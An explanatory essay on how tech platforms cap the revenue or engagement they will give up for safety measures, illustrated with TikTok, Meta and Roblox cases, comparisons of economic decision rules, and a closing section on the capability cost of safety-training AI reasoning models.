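The forecast in the same document was much lower than the ceiling. Staff expected no significant effect on stay time because the dashboard was "only improving awareness and is not an intervention." TikTok later found that the dashboard did not change how long minors used the app, and staff explained that minors "do not have executive function to control their screen time."

Other safety features came under similar limits. The Hawai‘i Attorney General's *Complaint* (2025) alleges in its second paragraph that TikTok "imposes strict limitations on any platform changes" that could reduce the time people spend on the app. The supporting evidence is in paragraphs 275, 285 and 286. Leadership told staff to stay within "guardrail metrics", keep the effect on stay time "within a reasonable threshold" and have no impact on retention. For several safety features, minors' stay time could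 fall by at most 5%. These passages concern tools for managing screen time, so they support a narrower claim than one about "any platform changes".

TikTok's limit on lost retention was zero, tighter than its 5% limit on lost time. Users under 15 averaged roughly 105 minutes a day, and a tenth of them averaged more than four hours. Someone who cut a four-hour habit by 12 minutes would be within the 5% limit, but someone who gave up TikTok after seeing the dashboard would count against retention. Taken literally, a limit of zero is nearly impossible to satisfy under a non-inferiority rule, because the measured effect of even a harmless change has a margin of error. TikTok presumably meant that a test should detect no drop.

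These limits can be converted very roughly into money. The Hawai‘i Attorney General cites an estimate that users under 18 brought in 35% of TikTok's American advertising revenue in 2022. If revenue falls in proportion to the time minors spend, the figures come out as follows:

| Tool | Fall in minors' time | Implied loss of US ad revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard and similar tools, ceiling | 5% | 1.75% |
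| 60-minute prompt, ceiling | 10% | 3.5% |
| 60-minute prompt, test result | 1.4% | 0.5% |

By this measure, TikTok was prepared to lose far more on one tool than the 0.15% Meta allowed its advertiser-vetting team. The comparison is loose, because Meta's figure was a share of worldwide revenue and TikTok could recover some of its loss by showing more ads per minute. TikTok could also easily allow large losses from tools that its staff expected to have almost no effect.

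### Costs that TikTok weighed without a fixed limit

The clearest case of TikTok holding back a safeguard because it would hurt growth concerns RETOUCH, a feature that smooths users' skin and can reshape their noses and jaws. Some employees "pushed hard" to make it slightly less prominent for users under 16, out of concern for their body image. For an extended period, TikTok rejected proposals based only on minors' safety because the reductions would have "impacted negatively key growth metrics." The state quotes no figure for the loss and no threshold that employees could have used to design an acceptable version.

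TikTok also considered what it would lose by raising the minimum age for livestream hosts from 16 to 18. After Forbes reported in April 2022 that adults were paying girls to perform sexualised acts on its livestreams, the company examined how valuable its young hosts were. It found 384,833 hosts aged 16 or 17, who had streamed for more than seven million minutes. TikTok raised the age, but Hawai‘i alleges that it waited six months to do so. Outside experts who advised TikTok on content also recommended a seven-second delay on live video, like the one television stations use to catch profanity. The product team told them it was "unwilling to consider" the idea.

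A platform can also limit a safeguard's effect on user time by ensuring that few people use it. TikTok has a tool that resets a user's recommendations, intended partly for people stuck in a stream of harmful videos. In May 2022 a product director wrote that the teams involved might be considering ways to "add friction" that would limit its adoption, such as making it hard to find or adding steps. Staff similarly predicted that letting people mute notifications would not affect time spent, because hardly anyone would do it. A tool that cuts its users' time by a fifth lowers the average by only 0.2% if one teenager in a hundred turns it on, which is well within a 5% limit.

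### The users TikTok left out of a safety change

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to make people less likely to see one harmful video after another. It kept a holdout group of 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. The company wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", or how strongly the app holds its users, according to *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg.

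The holdout group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok reviewed his account in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. The review is under a court seal, but Bloomberg obtained its contents. In his last two weeks, Nasca had seen 7,563 videos, or about 540 a day. Almost 10% broke TikTok's rules, and about 73% had themes the rules allowed, such as sadness or personal struggles. The reviewers wrote that TikTok's measures against repetitive content "did not take effect on this user by design".

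One person's history cannot establish whether the safer feed would have saved him or how well it worked for anyone else. Moderators could have removed the tenth of the videos that broke the rules, but TikTok allowed the 73%, and the danger came from seeing so many of them together. He lacked the protection against this that the withheld change was meant to provide.

TikTok's answer to Bloomberg did not address that problem. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reported that the company said it continued to "invest significantly in Trust & Safety", including in systems and teams that remove content violating its guidelines. Removing such content is a different safeguard from spacing out permitted videos.

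On 19 August 2026, US senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to TikTok about the experiment. They accused the company of withholding protection from millions of users, including children, to find out whether it would affect the "financial bottom-line". Stanciuc (2026), in *Two senators give TikTok until 1 September to explain its safety test*, reported that they asked 13 questions, including why TikTok had allowed minors into the test and when its executives learned of it. They also asked for a list of every American experiment in which TikTok had "withheld, disabled, delayed, or reduced a safety feature", with the number of minors in each. A complete list would show whether the 2021 test was unusual. TikTok had not commented when the letter became public.

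The Otago Daily Times' *Ghost in the machine?* (2026) later included a claim that TikTok had used a "placebo" safety feature in an experiment. People also use "placebo" loosely for any control group, so the word alone does not establish that anyone saw a fake feature. Showing users a fake feature would be worse than withholding a real one, because teenagers and their parents might think they were protected and be less careful. In a drug trial, patients who may receive a dummy pill agree to that beforehand.

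The 2021 test measured how much a safeguard reduced user time, but the reports on it do not describe a maximum reduction that TikTok had set in advance.

### Should a platform withhold a safeguard to measure it?

TikTok's 60-minute prompt is the best argument for holdouts. TikTok withheld the prompt from some teenagers, compared them with the rest, and found that it reduced use by only 92 seconds a day. Without that comparison, the prompt might have seemed effective, because it sounds like it should work and TikTok advertised it to parents as though it did.

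Some effects also take months to appear. Teenagers may obey a prompt in its first week but type the passcode without thinking by the tenth. A calmer feed might reduce viewing at first, then viewing might recover because people who feel better stay longer. In that case, a long holdout would keep managers from dropping the safeguard because of the early loss. Some safeguards may also backfire, for instance by leading people to search for what the algorithm no longer shows them.

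None of this requires 15 million people. Suppose that time on the app varies between users by about as much as its average, and that the holdout is small compared with the group that gets the safeguard. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of d, as a fraction of average time, the holdout needs roughly

n = (2.8 / d)²

users. Detecting a 1% change takes about 80,000 people, and detecting a change of 0.1% takes nearly eight million. A holdout of 15 million therefore makes sense for a company that cares about very small losses of engagement. It could also make sense for studying very rare harms. If a safeguard halves a harm that befalls one user in 10,000, a holdout of about 300,000 is enough to detect it, but for a harm that befalls one in a million the number is about 30 million. By Bloomberg's account, though, TikTok was studying stickiness.

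Medical researchers accept randomised trials only if experts are unsure which treatment is better. TikTok had reasons to think the old feed was worse. In a 2020 safety presentation, its employees warned that filter bubbles, in which the algorithm shows a user more and more of the same kind of video, could "serve potentially harmful content expeditiously." One employee who tried this with a test account was getting a stream of negative videos within 20 minutes and reported feeling sadder. Trials also require consent, with extra protection for children, and independent monitors can stop them early if one group is clearly doing worse. The senators asked about minors and about who knew, which suggests that outsiders can tell little about whether TikTok had similar safeguards.

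A defender of the test could argue that the 15 million users were no worse off than everybody had been before the change. If TikTok had never built the safer feed, all 150 million of its American users would have stayed on the old one, and there would have been no test to condemn. This is a fair defence of launching a safeguard in stages, since some users have to get it last. It is a much weaker defence of waiting up to a year after TikTok had judged the change good enough for 90% of its users.

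Platforms could learn most of what they need at less risk by using smaller holdout groups, giving everyone the safeguard after a few weeks, and measuring harm as well as engagement. Leaving out minors would be the simplest protection, but then nobody would learn how well a safeguard works for the people who may need it most. It might be better to move users out of the holdout as soon as their feeds fill with videos about self-harm. Analysts could still compare everyone by the group they started in. The measured effect would shrink somewhat, but that seems a minor drawback.

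### Facebook's ranking changes

Facebook has also traded use for safety, mostly without publishing a number. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about 5%. Facebook had thus accepted a loss as large as TikTok's 5% ceiling. The loss averaged about two minutes a day for each of the 1.4 billion people who then used Facebook daily.

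Later changes met more resistance. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and had trained a model to rank the bad ones lower in the feed. In a test, people saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. Staff wrote that the results were good except for the drop in sessions, which led them to test a weaker version. It left more of the bad posts in place but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. The company in effect treated any clear loss of sessions as too much, although the Times reported no written limit.

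Zuckerberg came closer to stating a rule in 2020. According to The Wall Street Journal's 2021 articles on leaked Facebook documents, staff wanted to stop boosting posts that the algorithm predicted people would reshare in long chains, because such posts were more likely to be false or divisive. Facebook had already done this for political and health content. An employee who briefed Zuckerberg on extending it wrote that the company would not launch "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", was a score based on comments, reshares and similar activity. The rule limited how much the change could reduce MSI but gave no number, so whoever decided what counted as "material" controlled how strict it was.

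### Instagram's like counts and private accounts

Instagram began hiding the number of likes on posts in a 2019 test, hoping to make people less anxious about their popularity. The evidence on whether it worked conflicts. The New York Times reported in 2021 that hiding likes did not relieve teenagers' social anxiety and that users interacted less with posts and ads. But in a court brief that became public in November 2025, lawyers suing Meta for harm to young people cited internal research showing that users became less likely to feel worse about themselves. Time's account of the brief also quotes an internal description of the change as "pretty negative to FB metrics". In May 2021, Instagram made hidden counts an option instead of the default. Even a modest loss of engagement was a sensible reason for that decision if hiding likes did little good, but if it did help, the decision resembles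 TikTok's handling of RETOUCH.

According to the same brief, Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 that Instagram make teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers could not see their posts without permission. The company asked its growth team to study the effect, and by 2020 the team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenage users a year. Time's description of the brief includes no maximum loss that Meta would accept. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

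Instagram made new accounts private by default for American users under 16 in July 2021. It extended the setting to 16- and 17-year-olds through Teen Accounts in September 2024, about five years after the researchers' recommendation.

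## Which safeguards does a ceiling let through, and would another rule do better?

A company with more possible safety measures than it is willing to pay for has to choose between them. Under a cost ceiling, the best it can do is pick the combination that avoids the most harm without costing more in total than the ceiling allows. Suppose measure i avoids hᵢ units of harm and costs cᵢ dollars in lost revenue, and let xᵢ be 1 if the company launches the measure and 0 if it doesn't. With n measures and a ceiling of M dollars, the company's task is to

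maximise h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … + hₙxₙ

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ M

The first line is the total harm that the launched measures avoid, and the second keeps their total cost at or below the ceiling.

A hypothetical platform has a ceiling of $100 million a year and four safety measures to choose from. One unit of harm could be a thousand people losing money to a scam.

| Measure | Harm avoided (units) | Cost | Cost per unit |
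|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $60 million | $1.5 million |
| B | 30 | $30 million | $1 million |
| C | 25 | $50 million | $2 million |
| D | 10 | $5 million | $0.5 million |

The best choice is D, B and A, which together avoid 80 units of harm for $95 million. C costs more than the remaining $5 million.

The platform could add C without raising the ceiling. If three quarters of A's cost comes from blocking harmless customers, better detection could cut A's cost from $60 million to $15 million and stop the same amount of harm. All four measures would then cost exactly $100 million and avoid 105 units of harm.

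### The value a ceiling puts on harm

At the original costs, the platform pays $1.5 million per unit for A but refuses to pay $2 million per unit for C. It therefore acts as though avoiding a unit of harm is worth somewhere between those amounts. This implied value is the ceiling's shadow price. If the platform could launch part of a measure, it would spend its last $5 million on a tenth of C, and every further $2 million of allowance would avoid one more unit. The shadow price would then be exactly $2 million, and the platform could make the same choices by launching every measure with

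cᵢ / hᵢ < $2 million

and spending whatever was left on C.

If a unit is a thousand scam victims, this ceiling implies that sparing one person is worth $1,500 but not $2,000, though the managers who set it may never have discussed what sparing somebody from harm is worth. Nobody outside Meta can do the same calculation for its 0.15% limit, because it requires knowing which measures the limit blocked and how much harm they would have prevented.

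Whether $100 million is the right ceiling depends on how much avoiding a unit of harm is worth. At $3 million per unit, all four measures are worth doing, but the ceiling blocks C, which would avoid $75 million of harm for $50 million. At $0.8 million, only D is worth doing, and the ceiling is too high because it lets through A and B, which together cost $90 million and avoid $56 million of harm.

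Ceilings also give odd results because companies usually can't launch part of a measure. If the platform lowered its ceiling to $90 million, its best choice would be A and B, which use all of it and avoid 70 units, but it would have to drop D, the best value of the four. A limit of $55 million on each measure would block only A, which avoids the most harm, and let through C, which costs more than A per unit avoided. If B, C and D are ready before A, they use $85 million of the original yearly ceiling and A no longer fits, so the platform avoids 65 units instead of 80.

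### A cap on cost, a price on harm or a cap on harm

The platform could instead put a price on harm, and launch any measure that costs less than a set amount per unit avoided. Or it could cap the harm and pay whatever it takes to stay under the cap. Suppose the platform's users would suffer 120 units of harm a year if it did nothing. A price of $1.8 million per unit and a cap of 40 remaining units both lead to the same choice as the $100 million ceiling, as long as the platform's forecasts are right. The rules diverge when the forecasts are wrong:

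| What happens | Cost capped at $100 million | Harm priced at $1.8 million per unit | Remaining harm capped at 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are right | A, B, D: avoids 80 units for $95 million | A, B, D: avoids 80 units for $95 million | A, B, D: avoids 80 units for $95 million |
| Costs double | B, D: avoids 40 units for $70 million | D: avoids 10 units for $10 million | A, B, D: avoids 80 units for $190 million |
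| Costs halve | All four: avoids 105 units for $72.5 million | All four: avoids 105 units for $72.5 million | A, B, D: avoids 80 units for $47.5 million |
| Harm doubles, and each measure avoids twice as much | A, B, D: avoids 160 units for $95 million | All four: avoids 210 units for $145 million | All four: avoids 210 units for $145 million |

The last row shows the main weakness of a ceiling, which is that it does not depend on harm. When harm doubles, C avoids it for $1 million per unit, which is cheaper than A was at the start, but C still does not fit under the ceiling. The formula includes harm only because it assumes that the team is trying to avoid as much as possible, and a team that avoided none would also be within the limit. Managers can raise a ceiling when harm grows, but somebody has to notice the growth and win the argument for a higher ceiling.

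Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains when a price works better than a fixed quantity. Martin Weitzman, an economist, imagined a planner who wants producers to supply something useful, such as clean air. The planner can either pay them a set price per unit or order a set amount. The ideal amount is the one at which the next unit would cost as much as it is worth. A planner who knows all the costs and benefits can get that amount either by ordering it or by offering a price equal to the cost of the last unit. But a planner who is unsure of the costs will make mistakes either way. With a price, producers supply too much or too little, and with an order, they supply the set amount even if it turns out to be far too expensive. If marginal cost and marginal benefit follow roughly straight lines, the expected advantage of the price is

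Δ = σ²(r − f) / 2r²

where σ² measures the planner's uncertainty about marginal cost, r is how steeply marginal cost rises as the quantity grows, and f is how steeply marginal benefit falls. The price is better if r is larger than f, and the order is better if f is larger. Greater uncertainty about costs raises the stakes without changing which one is better. Uncertainty about benefits drops out, provided it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs, because it does equal damage under both.

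A price suits scam losses because the ten-thousandth victim of a scam loses about as much as the first, so the benefit of preventing another case stays nearly constant and f is close to zero. A cap suits harms that jump at some threshold, such as Weitzman's example of the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Harmful videos may be somewhere in between, since a teenager can probably watch one sad video without harm but perhaps not hundreds in a row.

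A cost ceiling fixes neither the price of safety nor the amount, so it is not one of Weitzman's instruments. By reasoning similar to his, a ceiling makes most sense when losses beyond some threshold would do the company much more harm, as with a start-up that would run out of cash if its revenue fell by a tenth. A loss of 0.15% does not bring a company like Meta close to such a threshold.

A price also works better than separate ceilings when several teams work on safety and their costs differ. If each team has its own ceiling, the fraud team may have to drop a measure that costs $0.5 million per unit of harm prevented while the bullying team launches one that costs $2 million. A single price would prevent this, but only if the company can measure fraud and bullying in the same units.

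Weitzman himself doubted that internal prices work well in practice. He observed that companies almost never use them to allocate their own resources, and that Ford and General Motors had tried them in a limited way and gone back to ordinary planning. Online advertising may be an exception, because platforms already sell ad space by automated auction and can add a charge for bad ads, as Meta does with its penalty bids. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a similar system at Google, which changed its search auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, with more weight on whether people were satisfied after clicking. Google was mostly pricing harm to its own future business, but a platform could use the same method to charge for victims' losses.

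### Gross disproportion

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), expects employers to adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice involved is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This test, which deliberately favours safety, comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the judgment, under which the employer weighs the risk against the sacrifice "in money, time or trouble". SHP, a trade magazine, cautions that Edwards was a personal-injury claim and predates Britain's main workplace safety law.

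UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's advice that an association of pipeline operators published, expresses the test as a formula. A measure is not worth doing if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

HSE has no fixed method for choosing the factor, but its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb. They start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public they use 2 if the risk is low and 10 if it is high.

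The factor strongly affects which measures the invented platform has to adopt. If a unit of harm is worth $0.8 million, the ratio of cost to benefit is about 0.6 for D, 1.3 for B, 1.9 for A and 2.5 for C. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which amounts to a factor of 1, justifies only D. A factor of 2 requires D, B and A, the same measures that fit under the ceiling. A factor of 3 requires all four.

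The test also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave a measure out. HSE suggests that employers vary their assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes, especially if they are using the analysis to reject a measure. It does not let them rely on cost-benefit analysis alone or use it to justify falling short of established good practice. An inconclusive analysis therefore counts in the safeguard's favour, whereas it would count against the safeguard under the non-inferiority rule for revenue.

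HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* also tells employers to subtract their own savings, such as lower spending on replacing damaged equipment, from a measure's cost before comparing it with the benefits. A platform doing the same would subtract the money a scam filter saves it on refunds, complaints and fines. Courts and inspectors use the test for physical dangers, so applying it to scams or screen time is only an analogy. Multiplying the value of a lost hour by three or ten would be harder to defend than multiplying the value of a life.

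### What ceilings do well

A ceiling lets a team act without asking permission. A team that may lose $100 million a year doesn't need a meeting to approve a $5 million filter. A price on harm would give the team the same freedom, but only if it could measure the harm. Platforms can measure revenue to within a fraction of a percent, whereas many scam victims never report their losses and nobody knows exactly how much a calmer feed helps a teenager. Weitzman made a related point about mines that pollute nearby streams. Inspectors can hardly measure how much seeps into the ground, but they can easily check whether a mine has installed the required equipment, so a price on pollution is harder to apply than an equipment rule. Ease of measurement is probably the best argument for a ceiling. But a ceiling helps only if the company honours the allowance. Meta's safety staff still checked with the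 growth team before closing accounts that brought in about 0.02% of the company's revenue.

The need for predictable revenue is a weaker argument for ceilings, at least small ones. Companies do not forecast revenue precisely enough for a 0.15% loss to stand out. In February 2026 Match Group, which owns the dating app Tinder, forecast first-quarter revenue of $850 million to $860 million, a range more than 1% wide. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, originally gave a range more than 3% wide for its 2026 bookings, or sales.

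Companies can also plan for a loss without forbidding a larger one. Match Group expected tests of changes to Tinder's user experience to cost $14 million in the last quarter of 2025, and they cost $6 million. In its *MTCH Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company told investors that the cost of such tests was still "within the range that we planned". Not all of the changes were safety measures, but finance staff could plan for a safeguard in the same way.

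The best reason for a ceiling is that it protects customers who have done nothing wrong. A shop that loses its advertising account by mistake may lose most of its sales and have nobody to appeal to. A ceiling limits such mistakes and rewards a team for reducing them, as the cheaper version of A shows. But a ceiling that counts all lost revenue alike, as Meta's did, protects fraudsters as much as honest customers.

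A separate limit on mistakes would protect honest customers better. Suppose the invented platform allowed each measure to cost at most $10 million in revenue from harmless customers. That limit would have blocked the original version of A, which cost $45 million in such revenue, until the team improved its detection. The limit would then have allowed A, no matter how much revenue from scammers the platform lost. A platform would have to estimate how many of its bans are mistakes, for example by closely investigating a random sample.

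### Who pays for the measures that don't fit

When a ceiling blocks a measure, users bear the harm, but their losses don't count towards the limit. This matters especially for scam ads, which scammers buy because they expect to take more from victims than the ads cost. If a filter removes $100 million of ad revenue, and $90 million of it came from scammers who were at least breaking even, the filter spares victims at least $90 million. The platform records a loss of $100 million, but most of that money came from the victims. Some scammers would move to other platforms, so the true benefit is smaller, but it would have to be far smaller for the filter to do more harm than good.

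Lawsuits make companies pay some of these costs. Roblox set aside $57 million in the first quarter of 2026 for settlements with American states over youth safety and consumer protection, according to Roblox's *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026). That was about 4% of its revenue for the quarter. But settlements usually come years after the harm, so a team working under this year's ceiling has little reason to consider them.

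Ceilings may also favour measures that are cheap and visible, such as TikTok's 60-minute prompt. A useless measure that costs nothing uses none of the allowance, so it doesn't crowd out a better one, but managers may point to it as evidence that they have dealt with the problem. Cheap measures can also work well. Tinder's Face Check, which verifies users' faces, has cut interactions with bad actors by more than 50% where the company has introduced it, with "minimal impact to revenue", according to Match Group's *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* (2026). With so little effect on revenue, it would have passed almost any ceiling. Both claims are the company's own, but Match Group thought well enough of the results to begin testing the feature on Hinge, another of its apps.

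Larger changes to how a platform works are much less likely to fit under a ceiling. In January 2026 Roblox began requiring users everywhere to pass an age check before they could chat. In April it cut its forecast for the year's bookings from $8.28–8.55 billion to $7.33–7.60 billion, and blamed the age checks for the reduction (Quartz, 2026). The cut was about 11%, or 75 times Meta's 0.15% limit. Roblox kept the checks and planned further restrictions by age. So companies do adopt safeguards this expensive, but senior managers have to make the decision, because no team with a small allowance could.

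An annual ceiling is particularly unsuited to measures that cost a lot at the start and then work for years. Suppose a verification system costs $300 million in its first year and nothing afterwards, and avoids 40 units of harm a year for ten years. Its first-year cost is three times a $100 million ceiling, but over its lifetime it costs $0.75 million per unit of harm avoided, half as much as A. HSE deals with this by letting employers spread costs and benefits over a period such as ten years, after discounting those that come later. A company could do the same within a ceiling by letting teams borrow from future years.

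### Do short tests overstate the loss?

Removing a bad ad costs a platform money immediately, while any gain in users' trust takes months to develop. A four-week test of a scam filter will therefore measure the full cost but only part of the benefit to the company. If the lasting loss is much smaller than the measured one, a ceiling will block safeguards whose lasting loss is within the limit.

Google found a long-term effect of this kind in its search ads. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, conclude that people become more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the ads they have previously seen or clicked. The researchers showed two groups different ads, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what people had learned during the test. To track this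 learning during the test, they also showed the new ads to a different set of people each day. These people had almost always seen the old ads before, so comparing them with long-standing members of the test group showed how much habits had changed. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and the researchers say this was good for users and the business. They call the idea that more ads bring in more money "misguided when taking the long view".

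For 21 months, the music service Pandora varied the number of audio ads that listeners heard. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, report that the effect on listening was three times what a one-month test would have shown. A difference that large could reverse a decision. If a platform removes ads that bring in 2% of its revenue and use rises by 1% after a month, it appears to lose about 1% of revenue. If use eventually rises by 3%, it earns about 1% more than before.

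Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results give this argument less support. Since 2013 Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. In 2022 the researchers, several of whom worked for Meta, offered users from both groups money to give up Facebook for a month. The median user with ads wanted $31.04 and the median user without them wanted $31.95, a difference that could be due to chance. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, though perhaps only because the ads led them to other sites. If years of ordinary ads barely change what people think Facebook is worth, removing a few bad ones may not change it much. But medians are a poor way to detect the harm from scams, which can ruin a few people and leave most users unaffected.

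For other safeguards, short tests may understate the loss. Roblox said it lost more from its age checks than it had expected, because they restricted chat for users who had not passed, left those who had passed with fewer people to chat with, and slowed the arrival of new users. A test on 1% of users would miss most of the second effect, because nearly all of their friends could still chat. The losses continued into the third quarter of 2026. By then 64% of daily users had completed a check, and bookings were 12% lower than a year earlier and daily users 9% lower, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). The checks were only part of the reason, since two hit games had inflated the 2025 figures and Roblox had also changed how it recommends games.

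Short tests therefore probably exaggerate the cost of removing bad ads, but they may underestimate the cost of safeguards that limit contact between users. A platform could provisionally approve a promising ad filter even if its cost initially exceeds the ceiling, then use a small holdout group to decide after a year whether to keep it.

### Combining the rules

HSE's approach combines a cap on harm with a price. Its 2004 draft principles, which UKOPA (2004) also published, class the most serious risks as "unacceptable". A company must reduce those risks or stop the activity, whatever the cost, and the test of gross disproportion applies only to risks below that level. A platform could similarly refuse to tolerate the sexual exploitation of children on its livestreams, whatever the cost, and use a price for ordinary scams. It could still have senior managers review any measure that would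 cost more than a set amount of revenue, without blocking the measure in the meantime.

The hardest part is deciding who sets the dollar value of a unit of harm. A company that sets it at $0.8 million and uses no disproportion factor will launch only D, and its users would be better off under the $100 million ceiling. Managers whose bonuses depend on revenue have a reason to choose a low value. Governments already publish values for preventing deaths and injuries, and the UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* argues that using evidence-based values more widely would lead to more protection in some areas and less where the benefits do not justify the cost. The value is easier to find for scams, because banks and the police can often trace the money victims lose, so a platform could start by valuing each dollar stolen from a user at one dollar.

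## How much capability does it cost to make an AI model safe?

AI developers often measure the alignment tax (or "safety tax") in lost ability rather than lost revenue. Training a model to be safe can make it worse at mathematics or science, and published measurements of the loss range from about one percentage point on a standard test to almost forty. Much of the variation comes from differences in how researchers trained the models and what they compared them with.

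### Paying the tax or reducing it

Wiktionary's earliest example of the term *alignment tax* comes from a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, also traces the idea to Yudkowsky and credits Christiano with popularizing the term.

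Christiano distinguished paying the tax from reducing it, according to EA Forum's *alignment tax*. Paying it means persuading developers to accept the cost or helping them agree to accept it together. Reducing it means finding kinds of AI that are easier to make safe. Reducing the tax allows more safety under the same ceiling, as better fraud detection did for the hypothetical platform's measure A.

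Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing and human feedback used for alignment. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment adds before a model's release. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, had cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was based on. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could do the same work in three.

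Leike also proposed expressing the performance tax as the extra computing a model needs to recover its lost ability. If the aligned model matches the original only when it makes two attempts at every task and keeps the better one, it needs twice the computing, a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's version of this example gives 40% because he also counts the first attempt.) A company could convert this figure into money and compare it with a limit on lost revenue.

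How much tax a developer can tolerate depends on what the model is for. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But if a developer uses AI to do safety research that would otherwise cost 1% as much as building the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%.

The first measurements used models far weaker than today's. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in 2021 that larger models did not incur significant alignment taxes. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reported losses on some public language tests, which the company greatly reduced by mixing the original kind of training text back in. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recounts another Anthropic result from 2022, in which training from human feedback made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) worse at standard tests but improved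 models with 13 billion and 52 billion. At that point, the tax seemed likely to disappear as models grew.

### Refusal training on reasoning models

Large capability losses reappeared with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that had learned to reason from worked examples. Training on those examples had raised its average score on three math and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

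The researchers then trained the model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, using one of two datasets. DirectRefusal puts a short, fixed thought before each refusal, while SafeChain puts long reasoning before each answer. DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the average test score fell to 32.5%, lower than before the model learned to reason. SafeChain left the score at 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions. The development tax was tiny, since training on either dataset took no more than 15 minutes on eight chips, but the performance tax was large.

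Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models. This table shows how many points each model lost on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science:

| Model | Safety data | Points lost on GPQA | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 23.2 | 60.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 7.1 | 60.4% | 30.8% |
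| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 15.2 | 50.7% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 1.0 | 50.7% | 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 14.6 | 29.5% | 1.2% |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 8.1 | 29.5% | 30.5% |

A limit of two points would allow only SafeChain on DeepSeek32B, and that model still gave harmful answers to 42% of the questions. LIMO32B, in the last row, lost eight points and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. But a commercial developer would probably lose less capability by using a less crude method. Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, whereas DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 reasoning model, says it worked on harmlessness and reasoning in the same final stage.

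### How much of the loss is avoidable?

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the damage came from the style of the safety examples. Another model or a person had usually written them, so training taught the model to reason in an unfamiliar way. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model restate each example in its own words before they trained it, but kept the original when the restatement was too long or merely commented on the task.

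The model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before any safety training. Training on the original examples in R1-ACT, a safety dataset, cut this to 21.1%, while training on the restated examples cut it to 42.3%. The model's average safety score was 98.4% both times, so more than half of the original loss came from the style of the data and was unnecessary for that level of safety. Restating the examples in a second dataset, DirectRefusal, reduced the loss from 39 points to 9, but also lowered the safety score from 99.5% to 96.3%. Restating those in a third, STAR-1, recovered only three points.

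*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies a second cause. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to copy every word of an example answer, although only a few words may decide whether the answer is safe. The paper proposes letting the model write its own answers and concentrating corrections on the passages that matter for safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method in which the model copies example answers only as a warm-up, then practises on moderately difficult questions and is rewarded for answers that pass automatic checks.

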